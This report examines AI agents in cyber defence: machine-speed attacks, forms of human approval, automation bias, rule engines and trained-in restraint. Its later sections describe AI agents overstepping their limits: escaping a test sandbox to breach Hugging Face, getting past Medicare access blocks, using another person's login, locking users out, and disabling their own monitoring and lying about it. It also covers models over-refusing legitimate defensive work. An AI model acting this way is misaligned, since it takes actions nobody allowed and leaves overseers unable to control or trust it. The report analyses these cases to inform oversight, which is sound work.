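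Some gangs only break in, then hand their access to another gang that does the damage. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But the first gang now often installs the second gang's malware straight away, so the 22 seconds measure when the second gang gets access, which may be long before it does any harm. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the year's investigations by Mandiant, a Google company. Many intruders are slow, and the median intrusion Mandiant investigated lasted 14 days before anyone detected it.

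In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which attackers used its Claude model to do 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few. The model at times sent several requests a second. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that people stepped in at only a handful of decision points. Anthropic counted four to six per campaign, such as approving the move from scouting to breaking in. So the attackers also required human approval for their most important steps. Waiting for approval did them little harm, because a victim who hasn't noticed an intrusion will probably still be exposed the next day.

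The UK's AI Security Institute has since tested attacks with no people involved. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model use. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, taking a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

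The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, which is plenty of time to answer an alert, but nobody tested whether a security team would have noticed the attack. The low price may matter more than the speed. At $168 per attempt, an attacker could try a hundred companies for under $17,000, and each company would need its own defenders on duty.

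### How long people take

Security teams have long aimed to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and fix it in sixty. The first two targets are still fast enough, although Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) calls the rule obsolete. A team that met them would finish investigating after 11 minutes and have 18 left to isolate a machine before the average breakout. Few teams seem to be that fast. The 282 security leaders surveyed by the vendor Prophet Security in 2025 reported much longer times.

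| Event | Time | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest breakout of 2025 | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| First access to the start of data theft, in one intrusion | Under 4 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Average breakout | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Ransomware encrypts about 100,000 files (median of ten families) | 43 minutes | Splunk, 2022 |
| Average wait before anyone acts on an alert | 56 minutes | Prophet Security |
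| Average time to investigate an alert | 70 minutes | Prophet Security |
| First encryption to disconnection at the HSE | 4 hours 10 minutes | PwC |

On these averages, an intruder reaches a second machine before anyone has looked at the alert about the first. The survey figures are managers' estimates, and a team presumably looks at its most alarming alerts sooner. Still, small errors in the estimates would not close the gap.

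People could not review every event anyway. Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* reports that CrowdStrike's software selects more than 14 million events a day for further analysis, which lead to about 36,000 warnings to customers a year. At ten seconds per event, checking each day's events by hand would take almost 4,900 people working eight-hour shifts. CrowdStrike (2026) also reported in August that events triggered by AI agents were increasing 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people.

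### Four forms of approval

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. At one level the computer acts if the person approves, and at the next it acts unless the person objects in time. Military writers now describe the human as in, on or out of the loop. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* says a human is in the loop if the system needs authorisation to act, on the loop if a supervisor can override it, and out of the loop if it acts with no supervision. Pre-authorisation is probably the most useful form of approval for defenders, but none of these labels fits it well.

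| Form | What the person sees | If nobody answers | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | One request, with the evidence for it | Nothing happens | Too late, or approved unread |
| Approval of a class in advance | A written rule, weeks earlier | The agent acts within the rule | The rule doesn't fit the night's events |
| Veto window | One request and a countdown | The agent acts | The person is asleep or swamped |
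| Review afterwards | A log of what the agent did | Mistakes stay in place | Too late for anything irreversible |

Suppose ransomware starts at 01:00, as it did at the HSE, on a hospital laboratory server that delivers blood results. The hospital's agent detects the encryption at 01:01 and proposes to isolate the server, then wipe it and restore the previous night's copy. The only analyst on call is asleep at home.

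If the agent must ask about each action, it phones the analyst, who wakes on the third call, finds a laptop and approves the isolation at 01:35. At the median speed in Splunk's test, the ransomware would have encrypted about four-fifths of 100,000 files by then. Eleven requests for other machines are also waiting, and the analyst will be tempted to approve them all with one click. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that people in machine-speed systems will cope by bundling decisions or putting them off.

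Sometimes nobody responds to an alert. In 2013 the American retailer Target had security software that could delete malware automatically, but its security team had turned that function off, Bloomberg Businessweek later reported. The software raised the alarm before thieves had moved any card data out. A monitoring team in Bangalore passed the warning to headquarters, where nobody acted on it, and the thieves took 40 million card numbers.

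With approval in advance, the hospital's doctors and managers have already agreed that the agent may isolate any server that shows mass encryption. They made an exception for servers that the emergency department relies on, where the agent may block connections to other machines but must leave the blood results flowing. At 01:01 it does so without first waking the analyst. Yazdinejad and colleagues think much of machine-speed defence has to work like this, because safe operation can require action before any person could judge it. They call the mismatch a "governance latency gap", and their example is a power substation that the operator must isolate within milliseconds.

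However, the rule depends on an accurate list of exceptions. If a technician moved the blood bank's records to another server last month and nobody updated the list, the agent will cut off the blood bank and have the authority to do so.

A two-minute veto window would suit the isolation, since if nobody objects, the agent takes a step that staff can reverse. It would be dangerous for the wipe. If the analyst slept through the countdown, the agent would erase files that a decryption key might have recovered. Attackers can also choose to strike when nobody is likely to respond. Even an analyst who is awake may not receive the warning. The HSE lost its email and networked phones when it shut down its systems, so an agent that sent its warnings over the hospital's network could cut itself off from the person who is supposed to stop it.

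If people review the agent's actions only afterwards, the analyst reads the log at 08:00, confirms that isolating the server was right, and finds that at 03:00 the agent also isolated a pharmacy computer that was only installing an update. Reconnecting it takes a minute. If the agent had wiped it, the analyst could only establish who was to blame. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" only for what happens before or during an action. By that definition, which seems right here, people do not control an agent's irreversible actions if they only review them afterwards.

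Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, concludes that people need to shape an agent's task beforehand, watch it at work and reconstruct events afterwards, and that each practice has limits. A hospital can also combine forms of oversight by approving isolation in advance, requiring a person to decide on each wipe separately, and reviewing the whole log the next morning.

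### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues reported an experiment in which students monitored simulated flight instruments. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that mattered, while those with an aid that was usually right responded to only 59% of the events it missed. These students also followed the aid's recommendations about 65% of the time when the instruments contradicted them.

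Professionals also follow automated advice when it is wrong. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots shut the engine down although the other instruments showed no fire, and about two-thirds later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

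Rare mistakes are harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. So as an agent improves, its reviewer sees fewer mistakes and probably gets worse at noticing them. Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert, and a hospital could similarly add a few requests that deserve refusal to those its agent sends for approval. The hospital could then also measure how many of them the reviewer catches, which few organisations know.

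Approval fatigue happens when people get so many requests that they stop reading them. The largest body of evidence on AI agents comes from programming. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so the 93% doesn't prove that users were careless. But at that rate, a user who stopped reading the requests would rarely find out that they had approved something they shouldn't have.

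Attackers can exploit tired reviewers. In 2022 an intruder who had an Uber contractor's password sent repeated login requests to the contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one. An attacker who knows that a hospital's agent asks for approval before isolating any device could set off fifty false alarms before the real attack. The attacker may also influence what the reviewer reads. In 2025 researchers at the security company Checkmarx got Claude Code to show an approval request so long that the dangerous command scrolled out of sight.

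The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece from May 2026, asks what the human in the loop contributes. If reviewers redo the machine's work, most of the reason for having the machine is gone, but if they don't, they may add only delay. Its best example, which doesn't involve AI, is Microsoft's use of engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems. Pentagon rules restricted foreigners' access, so Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts often didn't understand what they were entering. An analyst who approves an agent's commands at 01:35 may be in much the same position.

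ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an advocacy group, goes further, claiming that supervision by people who can only override a system "collapses under realistic operational conditions". The experiments don't support so broad a claim, because the experienced radiologists still rejected nearly half of the wrong suggestions and they faced no opponent. EDPS (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, makes the more defensible claim that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to help where people were already better than the AI. A hospital analyst may be worse than the agent at recognising ransomware but much better at knowing which ward needs the server tonight,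 so the agent should ask about the ward when it requests approval.

### When a review is worth the delay

A poor reviewer can still be worth having if a mistake would be bad enough. Let $w$ be the share of the agent's proposed actions that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the reviewer catches, and $r$ the share of correct actions that the reviewer refuses by mistake. As before, $B$ is the loss that a correct action prevents and $H$ the harm that a wrong one does. If waiting for the answer costs $D$ per action, a review pays when

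$$wcH > (1-w)\,rB + D$$

The table shows the largest loss that the delay can cause before the review does more harm than good, for an agent that is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who mistakenly refuses 2% of its correct proposals, and $B = 100$.

| | Reviewer catches half of the mistakes | Reviewer catches a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation, where a mistake costs 100 | Less than nothing | Less than nothing |
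| Wipe, where a mistake costs 3,000 | 28 | 4 |

Reviewing the isolation does net harm even if the answer is instant, because the reviewer prevents more good than harm. For the wipe, even a reviewer who misses nine mistakes in ten adds a little value if the delay does almost no harm, and isolating the server first makes that possible. The evidence on automation bias is therefore a good argument against asking people to approve thousands of small steps, but a weak one against asking them about the few that nobody can undo. Asking less often should also raise $c$, since a reviewer who gets two requests a week has time to read them.

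The formula assumes that the agent proposes the same actions whether or not anyone checks them. If its designers become less careful because "a person approves it anyway", $w$ rises and the review may provide no benefit.

### What products already do alone

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption is probably the best-known product that contains attacks without asking a person first. When it detects ransomware or a similar attack with high confidence, it disables user accounts and cuts compromised machines off from the network. Microsoft says it disrupts a ransomware attack in three minutes on average. Customers can exclude accounts and machines in advance, and staff can undo its actions afterwards, so it combines approval in advance with later review. Most of its actions are reversible. Google's desktop program for Drive, its file storage service, does less. Since 2025 it has stopped copying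 files to the cloud when it detects signs of ransomware, which protects the stored copies but takes no action on the computer itself.

The three-minute figure comes from Microsoft itself. The company does not appear to publish how often customers reverse a containment, which a hospital would need to know before turning the feature on for its clinical systems. Other vendors' accuracy figures also call for caution. CrowdStrike advertises more than 98% accuracy for its alert-sorting product, but the company's research system made far more mistakes when Khanna and colleagues tested it on new alerts.

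Automated defenses can cause serious harm even when their error rate is low. In two past failures, software acted without human approval when there was no attacker. In April 2010, a McAfee antivirus update misidentified a vital Windows file as malware and quarantined it, which stopped computers from working properly. McAfee estimated that this affected fewer than one in two hundred of its corporate customers, but they included about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals, which postponed operations and turned away emergency patients who had no serious injuries. In January 2023, a faulty rule in Microsoft's Defender deleted program shortcuts from users' computers, and Microsoft's repair tool could restore only some of them.

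Britain's NCSC is building agents to find weaknesses and defend against them "without necessarily needing human intervention", according to Computer Weekly, but it warns organisations not to rely on such agents yet. In September the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argued in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers do. Martin (2026) summarises the reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacking agent gets a clear signal of success when its exploit works, but a defensive agent often has no such signal. The defensive agent also acts on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the outage it was supposed to prevent. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and answer for it. He would judge the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact,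 criticality, predictability and reversibility.

Requiring a person to weigh *each* action would, taken literally, rule out Microsoft's product. Having someone weigh each kind of action beforehand would allow the product. Chismon's list is well suited to this because someone can score most of its factors before an attack, without time pressure.

### What an approver needs from the agent

CSET's report on autonomous cyber defence lists six requirements drawn from interviews with experts, including observability, directability and auditability. Observability means operators get enough data for an accurate and current picture. Without it, the analyst at 01:35 can only trust the request. Directability means operators can redirect the agent or shut it down, and a veto depends on this. Auditability means the agent logs its decisions and reasons, even when it works too fast for anyone to follow,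 so that somebody can check later whether its actions were lawful and proportionate.

The other requirements affect how long an advance approval stays valid. Adaptability is the ability to cope with new threats, and transferability is the ability to work on a network unlike the one the agent trained on. A hospital that approved its agent after tests in spring should test it again once attackers change their methods or the hospital rebuilds its network. Security means protecting the agent from theft and compromise, because an intruder who takes it over can act under every approval the hospital has given it.

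CSET also wanted policymakers to set thresholds for how capable and trustworthy an agent must be, based on the risk of the decisions it may make, perhaps modelled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. The thresholds could vary with the threat. For example, a hospital might let its agent isolate more machines during a wave of ransomware against other hospitals. But an attacker who could fake the signs of such a wave could then widen the agent's powers.

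### Whether there is time to ask

The earlier calculation about waiting supports requiring human approval for irreversible actions. Once the laboratory server is off the network and the encryption has stopped, the agent can wait until the analyst is awake before wiping the server.

The Cipher Brief's article argues the opposite, that a review step can be a structural disadvantage against an opponent that doesn't have one. If an attacker's AI can turn a flaw into a weapon within minutes while the patch waits for review, the review "is, in some operational contexts, the step that ensures we lose". This argument is strong for patches and containment but much weaker for wiping disks or striking other people's servers. The article also calls for rules that distinguish reversible from irreversible actions, so the two positions are closer than they look.

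Some attacks leave no time for human approval. On the eve of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, attackers already inside Ukrainian networks released HermeticWiper, which makes computers unusable. Engineers analysed it within hours, but CSET notes that it was still disabling machines at least a month later. A person approving each response would have been far too slow for the computers hit in the first minutes. Protecting them required blocking the program or cutting the connection immediately. Both steps can be undone, so the wiper's speed is an argument for approving containment in advance.

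The difficult cases are those where containment fails or itself does lasting harm. Before a person can respond, an agent may have to cut the power and lose the evidence in memory, or isolate a machine that a patient depends on. Sometimes the assets at risk are on a system the defender doesn't control. In July 2017 a thief began emptying digital wallets through a flaw in their shared code. A group of volunteers used the same flaw to empty the remaining vulnerable wallets before the thief could, and later returned the money. They had no time to ask hundreds of owners for permission, and they saved far more than the thief took. An agent that did the same would need to be right, within minutes, about the flaw, the thief and its own ability to return everything.

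Owners can decide many of these cases before an attack. The hospital can decide that saving the laboratory's data matters more than preserving evidence, and authorize the agent to cut power to that server only. The wallets' owners could have named someone to move their money in an emergency. But an owner nobody has identified yet, such as the clinic behind a hijacked relay, can't agree to anything in advance, and the defender can't approve on the clinic's behalf.

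## Putting the rules into software, and whether agents keep to them

An approval in advance protects a hospital only if its agent keeps to the approved limits at 01:00, when nobody is watching. Developers can put a separate program, called a rule engine, between the agent and the machines it controls, so that each proposed action must pass a check before it runs. They can also train the AI model itself to show restraint. An agent may have both safeguards, but either can fail.

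### NATO's design and an early rule engine

In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (2019), Kott, Théron and colleagues in a NATO research group describe an agent that would destroy enemy malware on a military vehicle, ship or drone whose radio link the enemy may be jamming. The crew, if there is one, probably has neither the time nor the skill to fight malware, so the agent must plan and act mostly alone. It may delete or quarantine software, but only under rules of engagement and only on the computer where it runs, which rules out hacking back. Whenever there is a connection, a person must be able to observe the agent, redirect it and change its actions.

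The group admits that the agent may break a friendly computer or corrupt important data. It argues that commanders have to weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy might cause if the agent did nothing. The argument is weaker in a hospital, where breaking a computer could kill somebody.

The design calls for rules of engagement, but none of its listed components is dedicated to enforcing them. The components cover sensing, planning, choosing and executing actions, learning, and hiding from malware. A limit that exists only inside the agent could shift as the agent learns by itself.

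*REGARD* (Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) fills this gap with a rule engine that sits between the part of the agent that plans and the part that acts. Each rule names a source (a user or an internet address), a type of action (create, read, update or delete) and the part of the system that the action affects. When a proposed action matches a rule, the engine can allow it, allow and log it, refuse it, or substitute a different action. Optional code can handle conditions too complicated for simple matching.

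By default, the engine refuses anything that no rule covers. When two rules conflict, the stricter one wins. If one rule forbids deleting anything in the folder /users and another allows deleting /users/admin, the engine refuses to delete /users/admin. This is cautious, but nobody can add an exception to a broad ban. A hospital that forbids isolating clinical machines, and later wants to allow it for one waiting-room display, has to rewrite the ban. The hospital can still permit isolation broadly and forbid it for the emergency department's servers.

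Panigrahi and colleagues demonstrate the engine on a website and a network-management system, with two rules and two proposed actions for each. On the website, a forbidden action produces a "404" error, the usual message for a missing page. The demonstrations show that the engine applies its rules as written but don't measure how well a protected system survives an attack.

The rules also lack features a defender would want. Panigrahi and colleagues want some actions to wait for a person's confirmation, yet their example outcomes are only allow, allow with a log entry, and refuse. Confirmation would have to come through the optional code or the web page where administrators manage the rules. The basic rule also doesn't include the strength of the evidence, so a rule that lets an agent delete suspicious files applies whether the agent is 60% or 99% sure. An agent that may update a file but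 not delete it could still erase its contents.

### A sample rule

A fuller rule for the hospital laboratory server that ransomware attacks at 01:00 might look like this.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Target | Laboratory servers on the hospital's current list, except the blood bank's |
| Action | Block connections to other machines, but keep the one that carries blood results to the wards |
| Evidence | The file monitor counts 200 newly encrypted files within a minute, a second sensor agrees, and no approved file migration is under way |
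| Time limit | 60 minutes, after which the engine phones a second person |
| Approval | The medical director and the head of IT approved this action in advance, for 90 days; wiping a server needs a named person's approval each time |
| Rollback | Restore the saved firewall settings with a script that staff tested this month |

At 01:01 the agent proposes to block one server's connections. The engine looks up the server in the list, reads the count from the file monitor, checks the second sensor and the migration calendar, and confirms that the approval is still valid. It then saves the current firewall settings, changes them, writes a log entry and phones the analyst. If the agent also proposes to wipe the server, the engine refuses and queues the request for the analyst.

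The engine should read the evidence directly from the monitor. If the agent supplied the count, it could satisfy the rule with a wrong number, either by mistake or because an attacker had misled it. The engine should also be the only program with the firewall password. An agent that has the password can bypass the engine, just as the imaginary patching agent in the six agencies' guidance could delete logs because its account had permission.

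Choosing what happens when the time runs out is harder. If the block lifts automatically, ransomware may spread while the analyst sleeps, but if it stays, a mistaken block may last until morning. In this case blood results still reach the wards, so keeping the block and phoning somebody else does little harm. If the block also stopped the results, lifting it would probably be better unless a doctor decided otherwise.

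### SecODD, SENTINEL-RL and BlueSTAR

Three designs from 2026 go further than REGARD, but only BlueSTAR's developers tested their system against attacks on a running network.

SecODD adapts an idea from self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only under stated conditions, such as certain roads and weather. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, define the equivalent for a defensive agent as a set of permitted combinations:

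$$\text{ODD}_{\text{sec}} \subseteq \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{T} \times \mathcal{D} \times \mathcal{P}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of asset types, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of time windows, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of data sensitivity levels and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of possible responses. In the paper's example, the agent may isolate a test machine during supervised normal operation. It needs two people's approval to act on a live customer service, and it may not revoke every credential in the organisation. Four asset types, four time windows, three sensitivity levels and seven responses already give 336 combinations. Few organisations would review them all, so it helps that the agent may use only those on the permitted list.

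The limits can also change with the situation. A severe ransomware warning and recent proof that the system is intact can together temporarily allow the agent to isolate a live server. If information about planned maintenance is missing or out of date, the agent can only make suggestions. That is a sensible default, but an intruder who could enter a false maintenance notice or delete a real one could stop the agent from acting.

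SecODD also specifies what an auditor should check. The agent must not be able to rewrite its own logs, and operators need at least two independent ways to halt it. Staff must rehearse each rollback, and the agent loses the authority to act alone if a rehearsal fails. The organisation also uses records of staff response times to estimate the probability that a qualified person could override the agent in time.

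Kang and colleagues tried the audit on only two imagined incidents. In one, an agent sees files being renamed in bulk on an important server and isolates it, but the changes are part of an approved migration. The logs, the human override and the rollback all pass the audit. The permitted conditions fail because they did not account for the migration. In the other, a clock is wrong after maintenance, so one-time login codes fail. The agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack and revokes credentials across the organisation before anyone can approve. Kang and colleagues assigned the passes and failures themselves, so the exercise illustrates how an audit could work but is not evidence that one would prevent such mistakes.

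*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) limits its agent mainly by whether an action can be reversed. The agent may read logs freely. It may take reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox, after a second AI model has checked the reasoning, and it needs a person's approval for anything irreversible. It must also write a reversal script for every action it proposes, and the system first tries each containment step on a digital copy of the network. Requiring the script is a useful test because an agent that can't write one has probably found an irreversible action, but somebody still has to run the script to find out whether it works.

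The researchers tested detection on recorded data from Los Alamos National Laboratory. On eight days of data held out from training, 91% of the system's alarms were correct and it caught 87% of the malicious events. By the earlier formula, that 91% is high enough to justify acting on an alarm if a mistaken action does less than about ten times the harm that a correct one prevents. But the decision-making component could only look up information or give a verdict, so the test involved no real containment. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report no test of the reversal scripts.

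The description of SENTINEL-RL is also inconsistent about the most important point, which is when a person must approve an action. One passage allows reversible containment to run automatically, while others require a person's approval for any change to the network. The advertised median of 6.3 seconds supposedly includes human approval, but the detailed timings end when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, so the time the analyst takes to read it and decide must be added.

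*BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic tests, run on two practice networks with real Windows software, one connected to a power distribution system and the other to a water tank. BlueSTAR responds to clear signs of attack with fixed rules. A language model then reads summaries of the less certain evidence and a record of earlier actions, and chooses further steps from a fixed list.

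In one attack, an intruder with stolen administrator credentials targeted five financial files. The fixed rules alone lost all five because they tried to end a login session that did not exist. With the language model added, BlueSTAR lost none. The model had blocked the administrator account from logging in over the network and isolated the finance computer. In the three attacks with clear signs, the fixed rules did about as well without the model.

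The summaries were essential. When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini raw logs, without carrying out its choices, only 18 of the 469 actions it proposed were correct, and 313 would have isolated the defender's own machine. A rule engine could easily have blocked those 313, but only about one in nine of the rest was correct. With summaries, the same model proposed four actions, all correct.

BlueSTAR takes some irreversible actions without leaving them to people. Its fixed rules automatically delete user accounts and revoke certificates, both of which the researchers class as permanent steps. The language model only recommends changing a stolen administrator password, because nobody can reliably list all the programs that depend on that password. This division is defensible because deleting an account that an attacker created five minutes ago does no harm, while a rushed password change could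 stop services across the network.

If BlueSTAR deleted a real employee's account by mistake, the tests might not reveal the harm, because their score penalises unnecessary disruption only when the defender isolates or restarts machines. All seven scenarios involved an attack, so the tests also provide little evidence of how often BlueSTAR would disrupt ordinary work when there is no attack. Boboila and colleagues excluded attacks on the defender itself, and their attackers did not adapt to the defender's decisions.

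### Rules trained into models

Training can influence what a model does in situations that nobody foresaw, which a rule engine's written rules don't cover. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, a document it uses to train its general-access Claude models. It explains the reasons for most of its guidance and keeps a small number of firm rules. Under this guidance, a model should be especially careful with destructive actions, and the best time to stop and ask a person is usually just before one. A model that suspects wrongdoing should normally raise the concern or decline to continue, rather than take drastic action of its own.

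Anthropic's reasons apply well to defensive agents. A model often sees only part of the situation and cannot check what it reads. Someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful response, and many copies can repeat the same mistake. But the constitution gives no thresholds, so a model that finds ransomware on a server still has to judge whether a particular step is destructive and whether the danger justifies it. Anthropic also firmly forbids taking part in clearly harmful offensive cyber operations that could do substantial damage, but it isn't obvious whether that would cover disabling a stranger's hijacked server to stop an attack.

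Tests of an earlier Claude model showed why this guidance is needed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on the model's abilities and behaviour, describes tests in which the model had access to a computer's command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and an instruction to take initiative. It frequently locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police. In one case it reported a fictional drug company to US regulators for falsifying trial data. Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

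A defensive agent looks for wrongdoing and may need the power to lock people out. An attacker could plant false evidence that the hospital's IT staff were stealing patient records, and an agent that behaved like Opus 4 might lock out the people trying to stop the attack. Models from several companies, not only Anthropic, contacted the authorities in SnitchBench, a test that the developer Theo Browne published in 2025, when given an email tool and told to act boldly.

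Anthropic has reported such behaviour much less often in later models, but those models sometimes overreach in more ordinary ways. According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model sometimes went too far to finish a task. In one case it lacked the login it needed, found somebody else's, and used it without asking. Opus 4 had usually overstepped in response to apparent wrongdoing by its users. Overstepping to finish a task is probably more dangerous in a defensive agent, because it can happen during routine work.

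Microsoft's draft code of conduct from September 2026 requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). For the agent at 01:01, that would mean leaving the server unwiped and telling the analyst why. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

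### Models that refuse to help defenders

Training can also make a model too cautious, and a rule engine cannot help when a model refuses to do the work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which students defend live systems against professional hackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them.

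| Request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system's defences | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

Responding to an intrusion often takes several of these steps. If refusals were independent, an agent that had to analyse malware and then strengthen the system would get help with both only 37% of the time. A student who is refused can rephrase the question, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently and report that it has finished.

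The models refused more often when told that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that contained a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders), and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the statements, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. A plausible explanation is that attackers make the same claims to trick models, and a model can't verify them. The higher refusal rate is still a problem for a hospital whose agent's instructions begin by describing its authority.

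A better solution is to verify the user outside the conversation. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, checks who defenders are before giving them fuller help. Campbell and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024, and counted vague advice as a refusal, so their figures may be too high for current agents.

### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

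In the best-documented case of 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were doing offensive rather than defensive work. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. It had authorised them to attack the exercises inside an isolated environment, without open access to the internet. It had also switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

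On 8 July agents got out onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the exercises, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its systems. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 production machines, gained administrator control of a group of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

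There had been earlier warnings. In May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI took that service offline, changed some settings and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents were out again a day later.

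Training may have contributed too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence it had inadvertently rewarded some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. Rewarding results can therefore train a model out of the restraint that a company's guidelines require.

Afterwards OpenAI promised tighter network isolation, more monitoring of models' written reasoning, changes to training, and a central team for incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In July, however, the delay came before any such order, as eleven days passed between the agents' escape and the alarm.

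In June an OpenAI agent was assigned to research public spending on medicines. According to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page, it got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning tighter controls on AI.

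In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Earlier evidence on monitoring was more reassuring. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that began in March 2026, listed 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped and deceived. No agent in the catalogue had effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

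In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, the agents treated a block as an obstacle to the task. A defensive agent could easily do the same, because persistence is part of what makes it useful. BlueSTAR's language model beat the fixed rules partly because it detected when an earlier response had failed and tried a stronger one. If an agent treats a refusal by the rule engine as another failed response, it will look for a way around the refusal. The engine should therefore count refusals. After, say, three refused attempts on the same server, it could suspend the agent's authority and call a person.

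Checking each action separately also has limits. OpenAI's agents left many of their early messages using access that the company had given them for another purpose, so an engine that examined one message at a time might have found nothing to refuse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a partial remedy. OpenAI paused staff access to a model that works for long periods after it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not anticipated. The company restored limited access after adding tests, training the model further, and setting up monitoring that follows a whole run.

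### Just Security's guardrails

In August 2026 Just Security proposed eight guardrails for AI agents in the American programme that lets companies hack foreign criminals for the government. They are also a useful checklist for defensive agents, but the incidents of 2026 expose some weaknesses.

| Proposal | How it fares against the incidents |
|---|---|
| Test agents in secure practice networks | Useful, but the Hugging Face breach began in a test |
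| Have officials certify each system and inform Congress | Makes someone answerable, but would probably not have stopped these agents |
| Monitor agents in real time, including during tests | OpenAI had alarms in June and July and carried on testing |
| Build in ways to constrain or halt an agent | Helps only if someone uses them and the agent cannot weaken them |
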